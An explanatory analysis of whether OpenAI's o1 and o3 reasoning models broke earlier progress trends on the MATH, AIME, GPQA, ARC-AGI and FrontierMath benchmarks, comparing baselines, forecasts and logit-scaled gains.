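# Did the reasoning models of late 2024 break the trend on mathematics and abstraction benchmarks?

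## The benchmarks, the scores before September 2024, and what counts as a break in trend

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024, and a successor, o3, that December. Both scored far above earlier language models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and o3 also did so on abstract puzzles and research-level mathematics.

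Scores on some of these tests had been climbing for years before the reasoning models of late 2024, and scores on one had already jumped in 2022, far past what professional forecasters expected. On other tests, hardly anyone had measured earlier models. The size of the break therefore depends a good deal on the baseline and on how we define a break.

### How a reasoning model differs from GPT-4o

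GPT-4o was OpenAI's main general-purpose model in the summer of 2024. Evaluators commonly prompted it to write out its working, but the result was usually a short, textbook-style solution. o1, by contrast, learned to produce its chain of thought through reinforcement learning. Typically in this kind of training, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training then makes the chains that ended in correct answers more probable. OpenAI described its own version only in outline in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reporting that o1 learned to notice and correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into easier ones, and drop an approach that was failing.

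A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each fragment of text it writes, so an answer with twenty pages of working costs far more than one with half a page. Computation used to answer a question, rather than to train the model, is called test-time compute. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with both training compute and test-time compute. Unless it stated otherwise, OpenAI tested o1 at the highest test-time compute setting.

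An older way to use more computation on a question is to ask it many times, so benchmark tables often carry two scores for the same model. Pass@1 is the share of questions the model answers correctly in a single attempt. For cons@64, the evaluator collects 64 attempts at each question and marks only the most common final answer. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, gave the intuition for why voting helps: there are many ways to get a problem wrong and usually very few ways to get it right, so correct attempts agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. Voting raised GPT-4o's score on the science test GPQA Diamond slightly, from 50.6% at pass@1 to 56.1% at cons@64.

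Both measures differ from pass@k for larger k, which counts a question as solved if any one of k attempts is right. Picking out the right attempt requires already knowing the answer. A majority vote needs no answer key, so it can be used on questions whose answers are unknown, though it takes about 64 times as much compute as a single attempt.

### Five tests

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a fifteen-problem contest for strong high-school students in the United States and a qualifier for the national olympiad. Every answer is an integer and the exam is not multiple choice, so guessing gains almost no points. Students must qualify to sit the exam, and CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, puts their average score at about 3 out of 15, or 20%. According to OpenAI, a score of 13.9 on the 2024 exam would rank among the top 500 students in the country.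 Each problem is worth 6.7 percentage points on a single exam, so AIME scores are coarse unless the evaluator averages over many attempts.

MATH also takes its problems from school competitions, including AIME, but it is much larger. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced its 12,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, which cover seven subjects and have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. In one sample problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the model must work out how many different groups of two he can choose. He can take two yellows, which is one group, or two different colours out of four, which is six, so the answer is 7. The model must put its final answer in a marked box. A program then checks only whether that answer exactly matches the key, after normalising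 the notation so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same. Guessing would again score close to zero.

For a human comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the test problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right (40%), and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 (90%), missing two through arithmetic slips. The other four scored between these two or matched the medallist. With 20 problems and six people, these are rough estimates of human performance, as the researchers acknowledged, but commentators have since relied heavily on them.

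GPQA, short for "Google-proof" questions and answers, has 448 multiple-choice questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to resist an internet search. Each has four options, so blind guessing yields 25%. In a typical question shown in Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a public implementation of the test, two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the test-taker must choose which of four energy differences would let an observer tell them apart. By the uncertainty principle, a state's energy is uncertain by about Planck's reduced constant divided by its lifetime, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state. The answer is 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, the only option larger than this uncertainty.

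*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the original results. People with or working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions that they later recognised as flawed. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, with more than half an hour per question and unrestricted web access. Most published scores use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. Because the questions were selected this way, the original checkers' results can't serve as an expert baseline for Diamond. OpenAI recruited new experts for its own comparison, and the commonly used expert score on Diamond is 69.7%.

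Models can score below the 25% expected from random guessing on Diamond. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many of these tests independently, measured some small models at 13% to 15%. Their answers were not formatted as the instructions required, and a correct choice in the wrong format gets no credit.

François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1, originally called ARC, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to test how well a solver copes with something new, rather than how much it has learned. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, that share an unstated rule, such as filling every closed shape with the colour of its border. The solver must then produce the output for a new input grid. *ARCLE* (2024) gives the number of example pairs as two to five and lists the only prior knowledge a solver should need: notions of objects, goals and counting, and basic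 geometry and topology. A task counts as solved only if the whole grid is right, so guessing is very unlikely to succeed.

Ordinary people score below the 100% that Chollet held humans could reach. In *H-ARC*, LeGris and Vong (2024) collected attempts from 1,729 people on all 800 public tasks and found an average of 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the harder public evaluation tasks. Programs still scored well below both figures at the time.

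The last of the five, FrontierMath, did not exist when OpenAI announced o1. Epoch AI introduced it in late 2024, and *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that more than 70 mathematicians took part. The problems are original, cover most branches of modern mathematics and stay mostly unpublished to keep them out of training data. A model submits its answer as a short computer program that returns a mathematical object, often an integer, and gets 1 point or 0. The designers also required problems to be "guessproof", meaning that guesses and shortcuts should rarely succeed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take several days. Because this comparison with humans is in working time rather than a percentage, a model's score on FrontierMath has no obvious human equivalent.

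### The record on MATH

When Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH in March 2021, the best model they tried, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with extra mathematical training, scored 6.9%. GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, got 5.2% when shown a few worked examples. Accuracy rose so slowly with size that, by extrapolation, they estimated a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, some 24 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 had. They concluded that progress would have to come from new algorithms. They also found that models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering than when they answered at once, which looks odd in hindsight.

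Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva passed the 40% mark. Lewkowycz and colleagues, who described it in June 2022, started from an existing model called PaLM and continued its training on 38.5 billion tokens (fragments of text) from scientific papers and mathematical web pages. The largest version, with 540 billion parameters, wrote out its working and scored 33.6% with one attempt per problem. Voting over 64 attempts raised the score to 50.3%. PaLM without the extra training had scored 8.8%, so about 25 points of the gain came from better training data, about 17 from the vote, and hardly any from model size.

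Earlier forecasts show that the jump was a surprise. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the creators of MATH, commissioned predictions from professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind. He recounted in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that they expected a best score of 12.7% by the end of June 2022, and that he had thought their forecast of just over 50% by 2025 startlingly high. Minerva's result of 50.3% appeared on the day the 2022 question closed and was in the far tail of the forecasters' distribution. A separate group of forecasters with a strong record, whom Steinhardt paid about $2,500, had put that score at around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

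The single-attempt score of 33.6% was also more than twice what the forecasters expected, so a failure to allow for 64 attempts per problem would not fully explain their underestimate.

After that, the forecasts were no longer too low. Metaculus, another forecasting platform, resolved the first date of its question on the best MATH score at 69.6%, below the median of its crowd's final forecast. Steinhardt had made new predictions after the Minerva shock, and in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* he found that the June 2023 result fell at his 41st percentile, slightly below his median. MATH scores had jumped, and a year later they were rising at about the pace that informed people expected. None of these results came from a reasoning model like o1.

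### The state of play in summer 2024

By the first half of 2024, developers routinely published both MATH and GPQA scores for new models. Some of the figures below come directly from OpenAI. Others come second-hand from CodeSOTA, a copy of OpenAI's published results on Ecosyste.ms (a directory of open-source projects), and a machine-written summary of the same results in Edge's *OpenAI Simple Evals*. The GPT-4 figure is from OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025).

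| Model | Release | MATH | GPQA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | 39% | OpenAI |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 60.1% | – | CodeSOTA |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 72.2% | 49.1% | Ecosyste.ms |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 76.6% or 60.3% | 50.6% | CodeSOTA; OpenAI |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 71.1% | 59.4% | CodeSOTA; Edge |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 73.8% | 50.7% | CodeSOTA; Edge |

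The two MATH scores for GPT-4o deserve some suspicion because they differ by about sixteen percentage points. CodeSOTA lists 76.6%, while OpenAI gave 60.3% as the baseline in its post announcing o1. According to a footnote in *simple evals continue*, a modified copy of OpenAI's evaluation code, OpenAI switched to MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems, for o1 and later models. This may explain part of the gap, but the footnote also describes MATH-500 as having the same distribution as the full test, and the sampling error on 500 problems is only about two percentage points. A difference in prompting or marking probably explains the rest. The improvement from GPT-4o to o1 looks much larger if 60.3% is the starting point than if 76.6% is.

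The MATH problems have also been public since 2021, and Epoch AI warns that many developers have trained their models on mathematical material that may overlap with the test. Part of the rise in scores may come from that overlap.

GPQA was newer, and models had more room to improve on it. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out in November 2023, not far above the score expected from guessing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, claimed the best result for Claude 3 Opus in its *Claude 3 Model Card*, and then for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a June 2024 addendum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.4%, about ten points below the PhD-level experts.

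Evaluation settings greatly affect scores here too. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI ran the same model sixteen times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributed the difference to evaluation settings that developers often do not publish. The ten-point gap is half as large as the frontier's total gain on GPQA since GPT-4, where the frontier is the best score by any model released up to a given date.

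There were almost no AIME scores on record before September 2024, when OpenAI turned to the exam because, in its view, leading models did so well on MATH that it no longer separated them. The only earlier model in OpenAI's comparison is GPT-4o, which got 9.3% at pass@1 and 13.4% at cons@64 on the 2024 exam. (The text of the same post gives 12%, or 1.8 problems out of 15, which matches neither.) One model's results are not enough to establish a trend. Evaluators can still run older models on the exam, but GPT-4o solves only between one and two problems, so its weaker predecessors presumably solve one or none, and scores that close to zero are a poor measure of how quickly the underlying ability was growing. AIME therefore shows how large the change from GPT-4o to o1 was, but it is poor evidence on whether that change was larger than one should have expected.

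### Two kinds of break

A trend can break in two ways. A level shift is a one-off jump after which progress continues at its old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate itself. If y(t) is the best score at time t, and T is the date of the supposed break, one can write for all dates from T onwards

y(t) = a + b·t + d + g·(t − T)

with the last two terms absent before T. Here b is the old yearly rate, d is the level shift and g is the change in slope. "No break" means that d and g are both zero.

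Suppose a score has been rising by 10 points a year. A level shift of 8 points would put it 8 points ahead of the old trend after one month and still 8 points ahead after two years. Doubling the rate would put it less than 1 point ahead after one month and 20 points ahead after two years. A striking first result may reflect either change or both, and nobody can tell which on the day of release. Distinguishing them requires scores from later models, so results from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to whether the trend broke in 2024.

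AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technological progress, met this puzzle when it looked for sudden jumps in measures ranging from building heights to ship sizes. One jump it found was the Pyramid of Djoser, the first of the great Egyptian pyramids. Katja Grace (2020) judged that this jump was the beginning of a change in the growth rate of structure height. The next few pyramids were taller still, but after the tallest, nobody built anything higher for almost four thousand years, so even a real change of slope need not last.

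To compare jumps across such different things, AI Impacts needed a common unit, and it chose years of earlier progress. As its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out, one takes the size of the jump since the last record, divides by the previous yearly rate, and subtracts the years that actually went by:

years ahead = (new score − last score) / previous yearly rate − years elapsed

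In AI Impacts' worked example, a measure stands at 600 units and rises by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump of more than ten years substantial and one of more than a hundred large. It required at least two earlier data points, because a previous rate can't be calculated from fewer, and this requirement alone rules out AIME. It assumed a new, faster trend only after two jumps in a row.

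Strictly speaking, MATH in 2022 also fails the two-point rule, because the 2021 scores all date from the same moment. In place of the missing rate, we can use the forecast rise from 6.9% to 12.7% in about ten months, which is about 7 points a year. At that rate, Minerva's 50.3% was between five and six years ahead of schedule, and its single-attempt score was about three years ahead. The result surprised nearly everyone who had made a prediction, but it would still fall short of AI Impacts' threshold.

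The ten-year threshold fits benchmarks poorly because their scores stop at 100%. It suits ships and buildings, which have centuries of records and no fixed maximum. On GPQA, the frontier rose from GPT-4's 39% in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 59.4% in June 2024, or about 16 points a year. Even a perfect score from the next model would have been only about two and a half years of progress at that rate. Years of earlier progress remain a useful unit for benchmarks, but the maximum score puts a ten-year jump out of reach.

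The unit is also only as reliable as the rate in its denominator. The GPQA rate of 16 points a year counts from GPT-4's release in March 2023. Counting from November 2023, when the benchmark and its first scores were published, the same 20-point gain took seven months, a rate of 35 points a year. A model that arrived three months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 16 points higher would be almost nine months ahead of trend at the slower rate, but about two and a half months ahead at the faster one. Dating by release seems more defensible, since GPT-4 could presumably have scored the same 39% at its release had the test existed. Even so, the trend rests on a handful of models over fifteen months.

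The assumed shape of the trend can matter even more. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts looked at the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. It counted eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress when it assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when it fitted a hyperbolic curve to the same data.

### Why percentages mislead

On a benchmark the shape problem takes a particular form, because percentages squeeze progress at both ends. Near zero, a model may improve a great deal and still fail almost every question. Near 100 there is almost nothing left to gain. The usual remedy is to convert each score p, written as a fraction, to its logit:

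logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It is 0 at 50%, negative below that and positive above, and has no upper or lower limit. A nine-point rise from 50% to 59% adds 0.36 to the logit, while one from 90% to 99% adds 2.40 because the error rate falls by a factor of ten.

If a series of models started at a score of 2% and the logit of their scores rose by exactly 1 every year, the trend would have no break. The percentages would be as follows.

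| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −3.9 | −2.9 | −1.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Score | 2% | 5% | 13% | 29% | 53% | 75% | 89% | 96% |

Scores in the bottom row rise by 3 and 8 points in the first two years, then by 16 and 24. Someone watching them might well announce a breakthrough in year 3 or 4, and would report stagnation by year 7. Any new kind of model that arrives while a test is in its steep middle stretch will look revolutionary.

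The choice of scale also changes the trend in real scores. The best single-attempt scores on MATH were 6.9% in March 2021, 33.6% in June 2022 and, if one accepts the higher figure for GPT-4o, 76.6% in May 2024. In percentage points, progress was steady at 21 to 23 points a year. In logits, it slowed from about 1.5 a year in the first period to about 1.0 in the second. The baseline for judging o1 on MATH is therefore either a constant pace or a slowing one, and any later jump looks larger against a slowing pace.

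Logits are undefined for scores of exactly 0% or 100%, and near those limits a single question can change them greatly, especially on a fifteen-problem exam. Multiple-choice scores also need a correction for guessing before they are converted to logits. For GPQA, this means subtracting 25 points and dividing by 0.75, which lowers GPT-4's score from 39% to 19% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 59.4% to 46%, and raises the gain between them from 0.8 to 1.3 logits. Faulty questions also limit how high scores can go. If a few percent of the answer key is wrong, even a perfect model stalls below 100%, and its logit stops rising regardless of ability. Epoch AI's revision of FrontierMath in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

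Combining many tests is another way around the limits of any one. Epoch AI uses results from more than 42 benchmarks to estimate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that puts models on one scale even if they took different tests of different difficulty. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and the points are meaningful only for comparing models.

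## September 2024: o1 on competition mathematics and graduate science

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released two reasoning models to paying ChatGPT users: o1-preview, an early version of o1, and o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. The best scores in the announcement came from the full o1, which OpenAI did not release until December.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

OpenAI called the reinforcement learning behind o1 large-scale and very data-efficient, and its December system card (OpenAI, 2024) describes the training similarly. According to *Higher Reasoning*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, the card also lists the training data as public, licensed and proprietary text, code and images, with a focus on technical and academic material.

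The launch post does not state o1's size, its training compute, the problems it was trained on or how the algorithm graded its attempts. Training plausibly rewarded correct final answers, but the post does not confirm this.

Three of the researchers gave more detail in a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman, who had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, recalled a training run whose model beat every system the team had built specifically for that purpose. Its chains of thought were also different. When the model got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and look for another approach, which the team called backtracking. Brown said the team had long discussed how to build in this ability, but backtracking and self-correction appeared without being designed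 when they let the model think for longer as a baseline. These are the developers' recollections, which outsiders could not check.

Users could not see the backtracking either, because OpenAI showed them only a summary written by the model. OpenAI did not want to train the raw chain of thought to be presentable, so that the chain could one day reveal whether a model was trying to manipulate its user. It also did not want to show the public such unpolished text, and it cited competitive advantage. Brown compared the decision to keeping a model's weights private.

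OpenAI did publish a few complete chains of thought from o1-preview as samples. In one of them, included in *Imparare a ragionare con gli LLM* (2024), the Italian edition of the launch post, o1-preview solves a cipher. The prompt gives one coded phrase with its solution, "Think step by step", and a second phrase to decode. GPT-4o suggested some ways to divide up the letters and then asked for more rules. o1-preview worked out that two letters must stand for one, because every coded word was twice as long as its solution. It tried adding the two letters' positions in the alphabet, then subtracting them, and eventually averaged them. O is the 15th letter and Y the 25th, so OY stands for T, the 20th. Near the end it miscounted the last word as 22 letters, was left with an unpaired letter, recounted and found 20. The decoded message was that there are three R's in "strawberry". Most of the chain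 consists of wrong guesses and checks, which a textbook-style solution would leave out.

### The two AIME charts

The launch post also contains two scatter plots of o1's single-attempt accuracy on AIME against compute, shown on a logarithmic scale. One plot shows compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other shows compute used to answer the questions, known as test-time compute. Accuracy climbs steadily in both. In *OpenAI o1 results*, ARC Prize, which runs a contest on the ARC-AGI puzzles, describes the test-time plot as log-linear, meaning that accuracy rises linearly as compute grows exponentially. OpenAI published no compute figures with the plots, so nobody else could work out how much compute a point of accuracy required.

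Both plots are relevant to whether the rate of progress would change, although neither shows progress over calendar time. Until then, developers had improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more text, and many people worried that money or data would soon run out. Brown argued that o1 had opened another dimension for scaling, still mostly unused, and that this mattered more than anything o1-preview could do at the time. If he was right, September 2024 could mark a change in slope as well as a one-off jump.

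The plots are weak evidence for that. They cover one exam and one developer's model, and a straight line on a percentage scale has to flatten before it reaches 100. Each further gain along such a line also requires multiplying the compute again. Brown expected diminishing returns from longer thinking. OpenAI wrote that the limits on scaling this approach differed from those of ordinary training and that it was still investigating them.

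### The launch scores

The table gives OpenAI's single-attempt scores from the launch post, with the gain from GPT-4o to o1 in percentage points and in logits.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 65.1 | 3.3 |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% | 34.5 | 2.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 26.7 | 1.2 |

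On AIME, GPT-4o scored 0.093 and o1 scored 0.744. In logits, that is a rise from −2.28 to 1.07, or about 3.3. The odds of solving a problem rose 28-fold, from about 1:10 to almost 3:1. They rose 12-fold on MATH and a little over threefold on GPQA.

The three tests rank in the same order by gain on either scale, but the gaps between them differ. In percentage points, the AIME gain is almost twice the MATH gain. In logits it is only about a third larger, because o1's MATH score is close to 100%, where each percentage point is worth more logits. Correcting the GPQA scores for guessing raises the GPQA gain from 1.2 to 1.5 logits, still the smallest of the three. The AIME gain falls to 3.1 logits if GPT-4o's score is taken as 12%, the post's other figure.

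o1 therefore improved most on problems that take many steps and little specialist knowledge. Brown's explanation was that longer thinking helps when a solution is hard to find but easy to recognise, as in a Sudoku. It does not help someone who has never learned the capital of Bhutan.

o1-mini's scores fit this explanation. OpenAI (2024) reported that the small model went through the same reinforcement learning pipeline as o1 and scored 70.0% on AIME and 90.0% on MATH. It thus beat o1-preview on both mathematics tests, but on GPQA it got only 60.0%, about 13 points less than o1-preview. OpenAI put this down to a lack of broad world knowledge. The comparison is not a clean experiment, since OpenAI had also tilted o1-mini's earlier training towards science and mathematics. But it does suggest that the new training went a long way on competition problems even in a small model, while GPQA also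 rewarded the facts that a larger model retains.

OpenAI's best-known claim about AIME is that o1 would place among the top 500 students in the country. OpenAI cited a score of 13.9 out of 15 for this ranking, which o1 reached only when OpenAI generated 1,000 attempts per problem and used a learned scoring function to choose among them. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 11.1. In its o1-mini post, OpenAI claims roughly the same rank for a score of about 11, so o1 may have qualified without the extra attempts, but OpenAI doesn't give the cutoff in either post.

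### Did the scores hold up?

OpenAI ran o1 at maximum test-time compute in its September tests, and outsiders could not repeat them for almost three months. The version released to developers on 17 December did about as well. OpenAI (2024) reported 79.2% on AIME, 96.4% on MATH and 75.7% on GPQA Diamond, and said the model used 60% fewer reasoning tokens than o1-preview on an average request. It did not say how long it let the model reason in these tests. The same table lists o1-preview at 42.0% on AIME, compared with 44.6% in September. The difference is less than half a problem on a 15-problem exam, and gives a rough idea of how much such scores vary between runs.

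Epoch AI's independent results agree with OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *o1* lists the December model's scores as 73% on OTIS Mock AIME (practice exams in the AIME format), 95% on the hardest of the five levels of MATH, and 77% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* lists 6%, 51% and 49% on the same tests. The gains are 3.7, 2.9 and 1.2 logits, so the gain is again largest on competition problems and smallest on GPQA. Since the mock exams contain different problems from the 2024 AIME, o1's result on that exam was not due to luck with its particular questions.

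### Why GPT-4o has two MATH scores

The MATH jump in OpenAI's table starts from the lower and more doubtful of GPT-4o's two scores, 60.3% rather than 76.6%.

A change in GPT-4o can't explain the gap. OpenAI's public table of results, *simple-evals*, lists 76.6% for the May 2024 version and 75.9% for the August one. The November version scored only 68.5%, but it came out too late to account for the gap.

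The switch to MATH-500, the 500-problem sample, looks like a weak explanation too. OpenAI's post on o1-mini labels the 60.3% as a MATH-500 score, but others who ran GPT-4o on it got much higher scores. LayerLens reports 73.2%, and Design for Online's *OpenAI* listing, which draws on data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives 79.1% for the May version. These are second-tier sources, but both scores are much closer to 76.6% than to 60.3%.

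GPT-4o's 51% on the hardest level, as measured by Epoch AI, also suggests that 60.3% is too low. That level contains about a quarter of the test problems, so to average 60.3% overall, GPT-4o would have had to solve only about 64% of the easier problems. An average of 76.6% would mean it solved 86% of them, which is a much more believable gap between easy and hard problems.

The remaining possible causes are the prompt and the marking. For example, a marking program may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. OpenAI does not explain the change in its posts. With a baseline of 76.6%, the MATH jump is 1.7 logits instead of 2.5, only slightly more than the 1.5 for GPQA after correcting for guessing. The conclusion that the jump was larger on MATH than on GPQA therefore depends mostly on Epoch AI's figures for the hardest problems, where the gap between the two jumps is wide.

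### Starting from the best rival

OpenAI compared o1 with its own GPT-4o, but a claim about the trend should use the best earlier model from any developer as its baseline. On GPQA, that was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had reached 59.4% by June. Measured against it, o1's gain falls from 26.7 to 17.9 percentage points, a third less, and from 1.2 to 0.8 logits (or from 1.5 to 1.0 after correcting for guessing).

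The best GPQA scores had risen by about 16 points a year since GPT-4's release. At that pace, o1's September score was about ten months ahead of trend, and o1-preview, the model people could use, was about seven months ahead. Measured from GPQA's publication, the pace was 35 points a year, which reduces the leads to three months for o1 and two for o1-preview. On either measure, o1 was less than a year ahead of trend on graduate science, and a lead of two or three months could easily be noise in so short a series.

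GPT-4o was a weak baseline in mathematics as well, at least by that autumn. Epoch AI lists a non-reasoning model that Google DeepMind released on 24 September 2024 at 23% on OTIS Mock AIME and 70% on the hardest MATH problems. Measured from this model, o1's jumps fall to 2.2 and 2.1 logits. They are still large, and o1 solved about three times as many mock AIME problems as the Google model. But the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models from early 2024 on Epoch AI's GPT-4o page all scored between 4% and 7% on the mock AIME, so conventional models were improving on this kind of problem too. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o counts all of that improvement as an effect of reasoning training.

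### Physics, chemistry and biology

o1's gain on GPQA Diamond was very uneven across subjects. The scores below are again OpenAI's, from single attempts. OpenAI did not publish the number of questions per subject, but its majority-vote scores fit whole numbers of correct answers out of 86, 93 and 19, which add up to the full 198.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Gain in logits |
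|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% | 2.2 |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% | 1.0 |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% | 0.3 |

Weighted by the number of questions, physics contributed 14.5 of the 26.7 points that o1 gained over GPT-4o, chemistry 11.5 and biology less than one. In logits, the gain on physics is almost as large as the gain on MATH. Many physics questions, like the one about the two quantum states, can be answered by choosing a formula and calculating with it, so they resemble contest problems more than questions about cells or genes do.

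The biology figure is too noisy to show much on its own. Each question is worth 5.3 points, so o1's gain over GPT-4o is only about one and a half questions. With majority voting, o1 got one fewer biology question right than o1-preview. The difference between physics and chemistry is based on far more questions, so it is better evidence that the gain depended on the kind of problem.

### The comparison with PhDs

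OpenAI said in the first paragraph of its announcement that o1 exceeded the accuracy of human PhDs on GPQA, but the text of the post doesn't give the score of the PhD holders it recruited for the comparison. Against the commonly used human baseline of 69.7%, o1's 77.3% is 7.6 points higher, or about fifteen questions out of 198. o1-preview's lead was 3.6 points, or about seven questions. The sampling error on each score is around three points, so o1-preview's lead could be chance. o1's lead is harder to dismiss as chance, particularly since Epoch AI measured almost the same score.

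OpenAI's post does not report how many experts took part, how long they had, whether they could look things up or what incentive they had to score well. It also omits their results by subject. If they did equally well in all three subjects, o1 was 23 points ahead of them in physics, about level in biology and five points behind in chemistry. OpenAI's summary would then have been more accurate if it had claimed only that o1 outperformed PhDs on physics questions.

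OpenAI cautioned that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in every respect, only better at some problems that a PhD should be able to solve. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, Brown explained that an exam can serve as a proxy for a person's wider abilities because people who do well on it tend to be good at related things, but that the same score means something else for a model. Lightman, using himself as an example, said o1 was already better than he was at mathematics and would have replaced him if his job had been solving AIME problems, but was not as good a software engineer.

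### Where o1 gained little

On several older tests o1 hardly improved on GPT-4o, often because GPT-4o's scores were already high. In OpenAI's results table, GPT-4o scored about 90% on MGSM, a set of primary-school mathematics problems in several languages, while o1-preview scored 90.8% and o1 scored 89.3%. On HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, o1-preview scored 92.4%, compared with 90% to 91% for GPT-4o. On DROP, which tests reading comprehension, o1-preview scored 74.8%, below GPT-4o's roughly 80% to 84%, although the full o1 later reached 90.2%.

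SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, is more informative because it left plenty of room for improvement. The August version of GPT-4o answered 40.1% correctly and o1 answered 42.6%, a gain of 0.1 logits compared with 3.3 on AIME. The gain may be small partly because o1 declined more questions. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer more often than the GPT-4o models did, perhaps because they could detect when they lacked the answer. GPT-4.5, a large conventional model that OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 62.5% on SimpleQA, about 20 points more than o1, but 69.5% on GPQA and 87.1% on MATH, well below o1 on both. Larger model size evidently helped more with factual recall, and reasoning training with mathematics and science.

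People also did not always prefer the new models' answers. OpenAI showed human trainers anonymous responses from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult open-ended prompts. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a wide margin in data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks. A similar comparison with o1-mini also showed no preference for the reasoning model in language-focused work. According to Brown, people at OpenAI debated before the launch whether the public would be disappointed that o1 was not better at everything. Epoch AI lists the December version of o1 at only 31% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

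## December 2024 to April 2025: o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three months after o1, and invited ARC Prize to present one of the results. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation, compared with 35% for the full o1 at its highest setting. The o3 scores came from an early model, now usually called o3-preview. OpenAI released a different model as o3 in April 2025, and its best usable score in ARC Prize's tests was 53%.

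ARC-AGI-1 scores come from three sets of puzzles. Anyone can download the 400 public evaluation tasks, along with 400 easier training tasks. ARC Prize keeps a private set of 100 tasks for its contest, where programs run on the contest's servers without internet access. OpenAI's models run only on outside servers, so in mid-2024 ARC Prize added a semi-private set of another 100 tasks for testing commercial models. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *ARC-AGI-2* that the public evaluation tasks are generally easier than the private ones, so systems tend to score higher on them.

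### Conventional models and o1

The September 2024 scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and the full o1's scores come from ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025).

| Model | Semi-private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% |
| o1-mini | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| o1-preview | 18% | 21.2% |
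| o1, low effort | 20.5% | – |
| o1, medium effort | 31% | – |
| o1, high effort | 35% | – |

GPT-3 had scored 0% on these puzzles in 2020. Developers then scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold by early 2024, according to Chollet and colleagues, but GPT-4o scored only 5%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another conventional model, did much better and almost matched the reasoning model o1-preview. o1-preview solved four more tasks out of 100 on the semi-private set, a difference within sampling error, and about one more out of 400 on the public set. It took 4.2 minutes per task, compared with 0.3 for Claude. The first publicly available reasoning model therefore hardly improved on existing models on ARC-AGI-1, in the same month that o1's AIME score made headlines.

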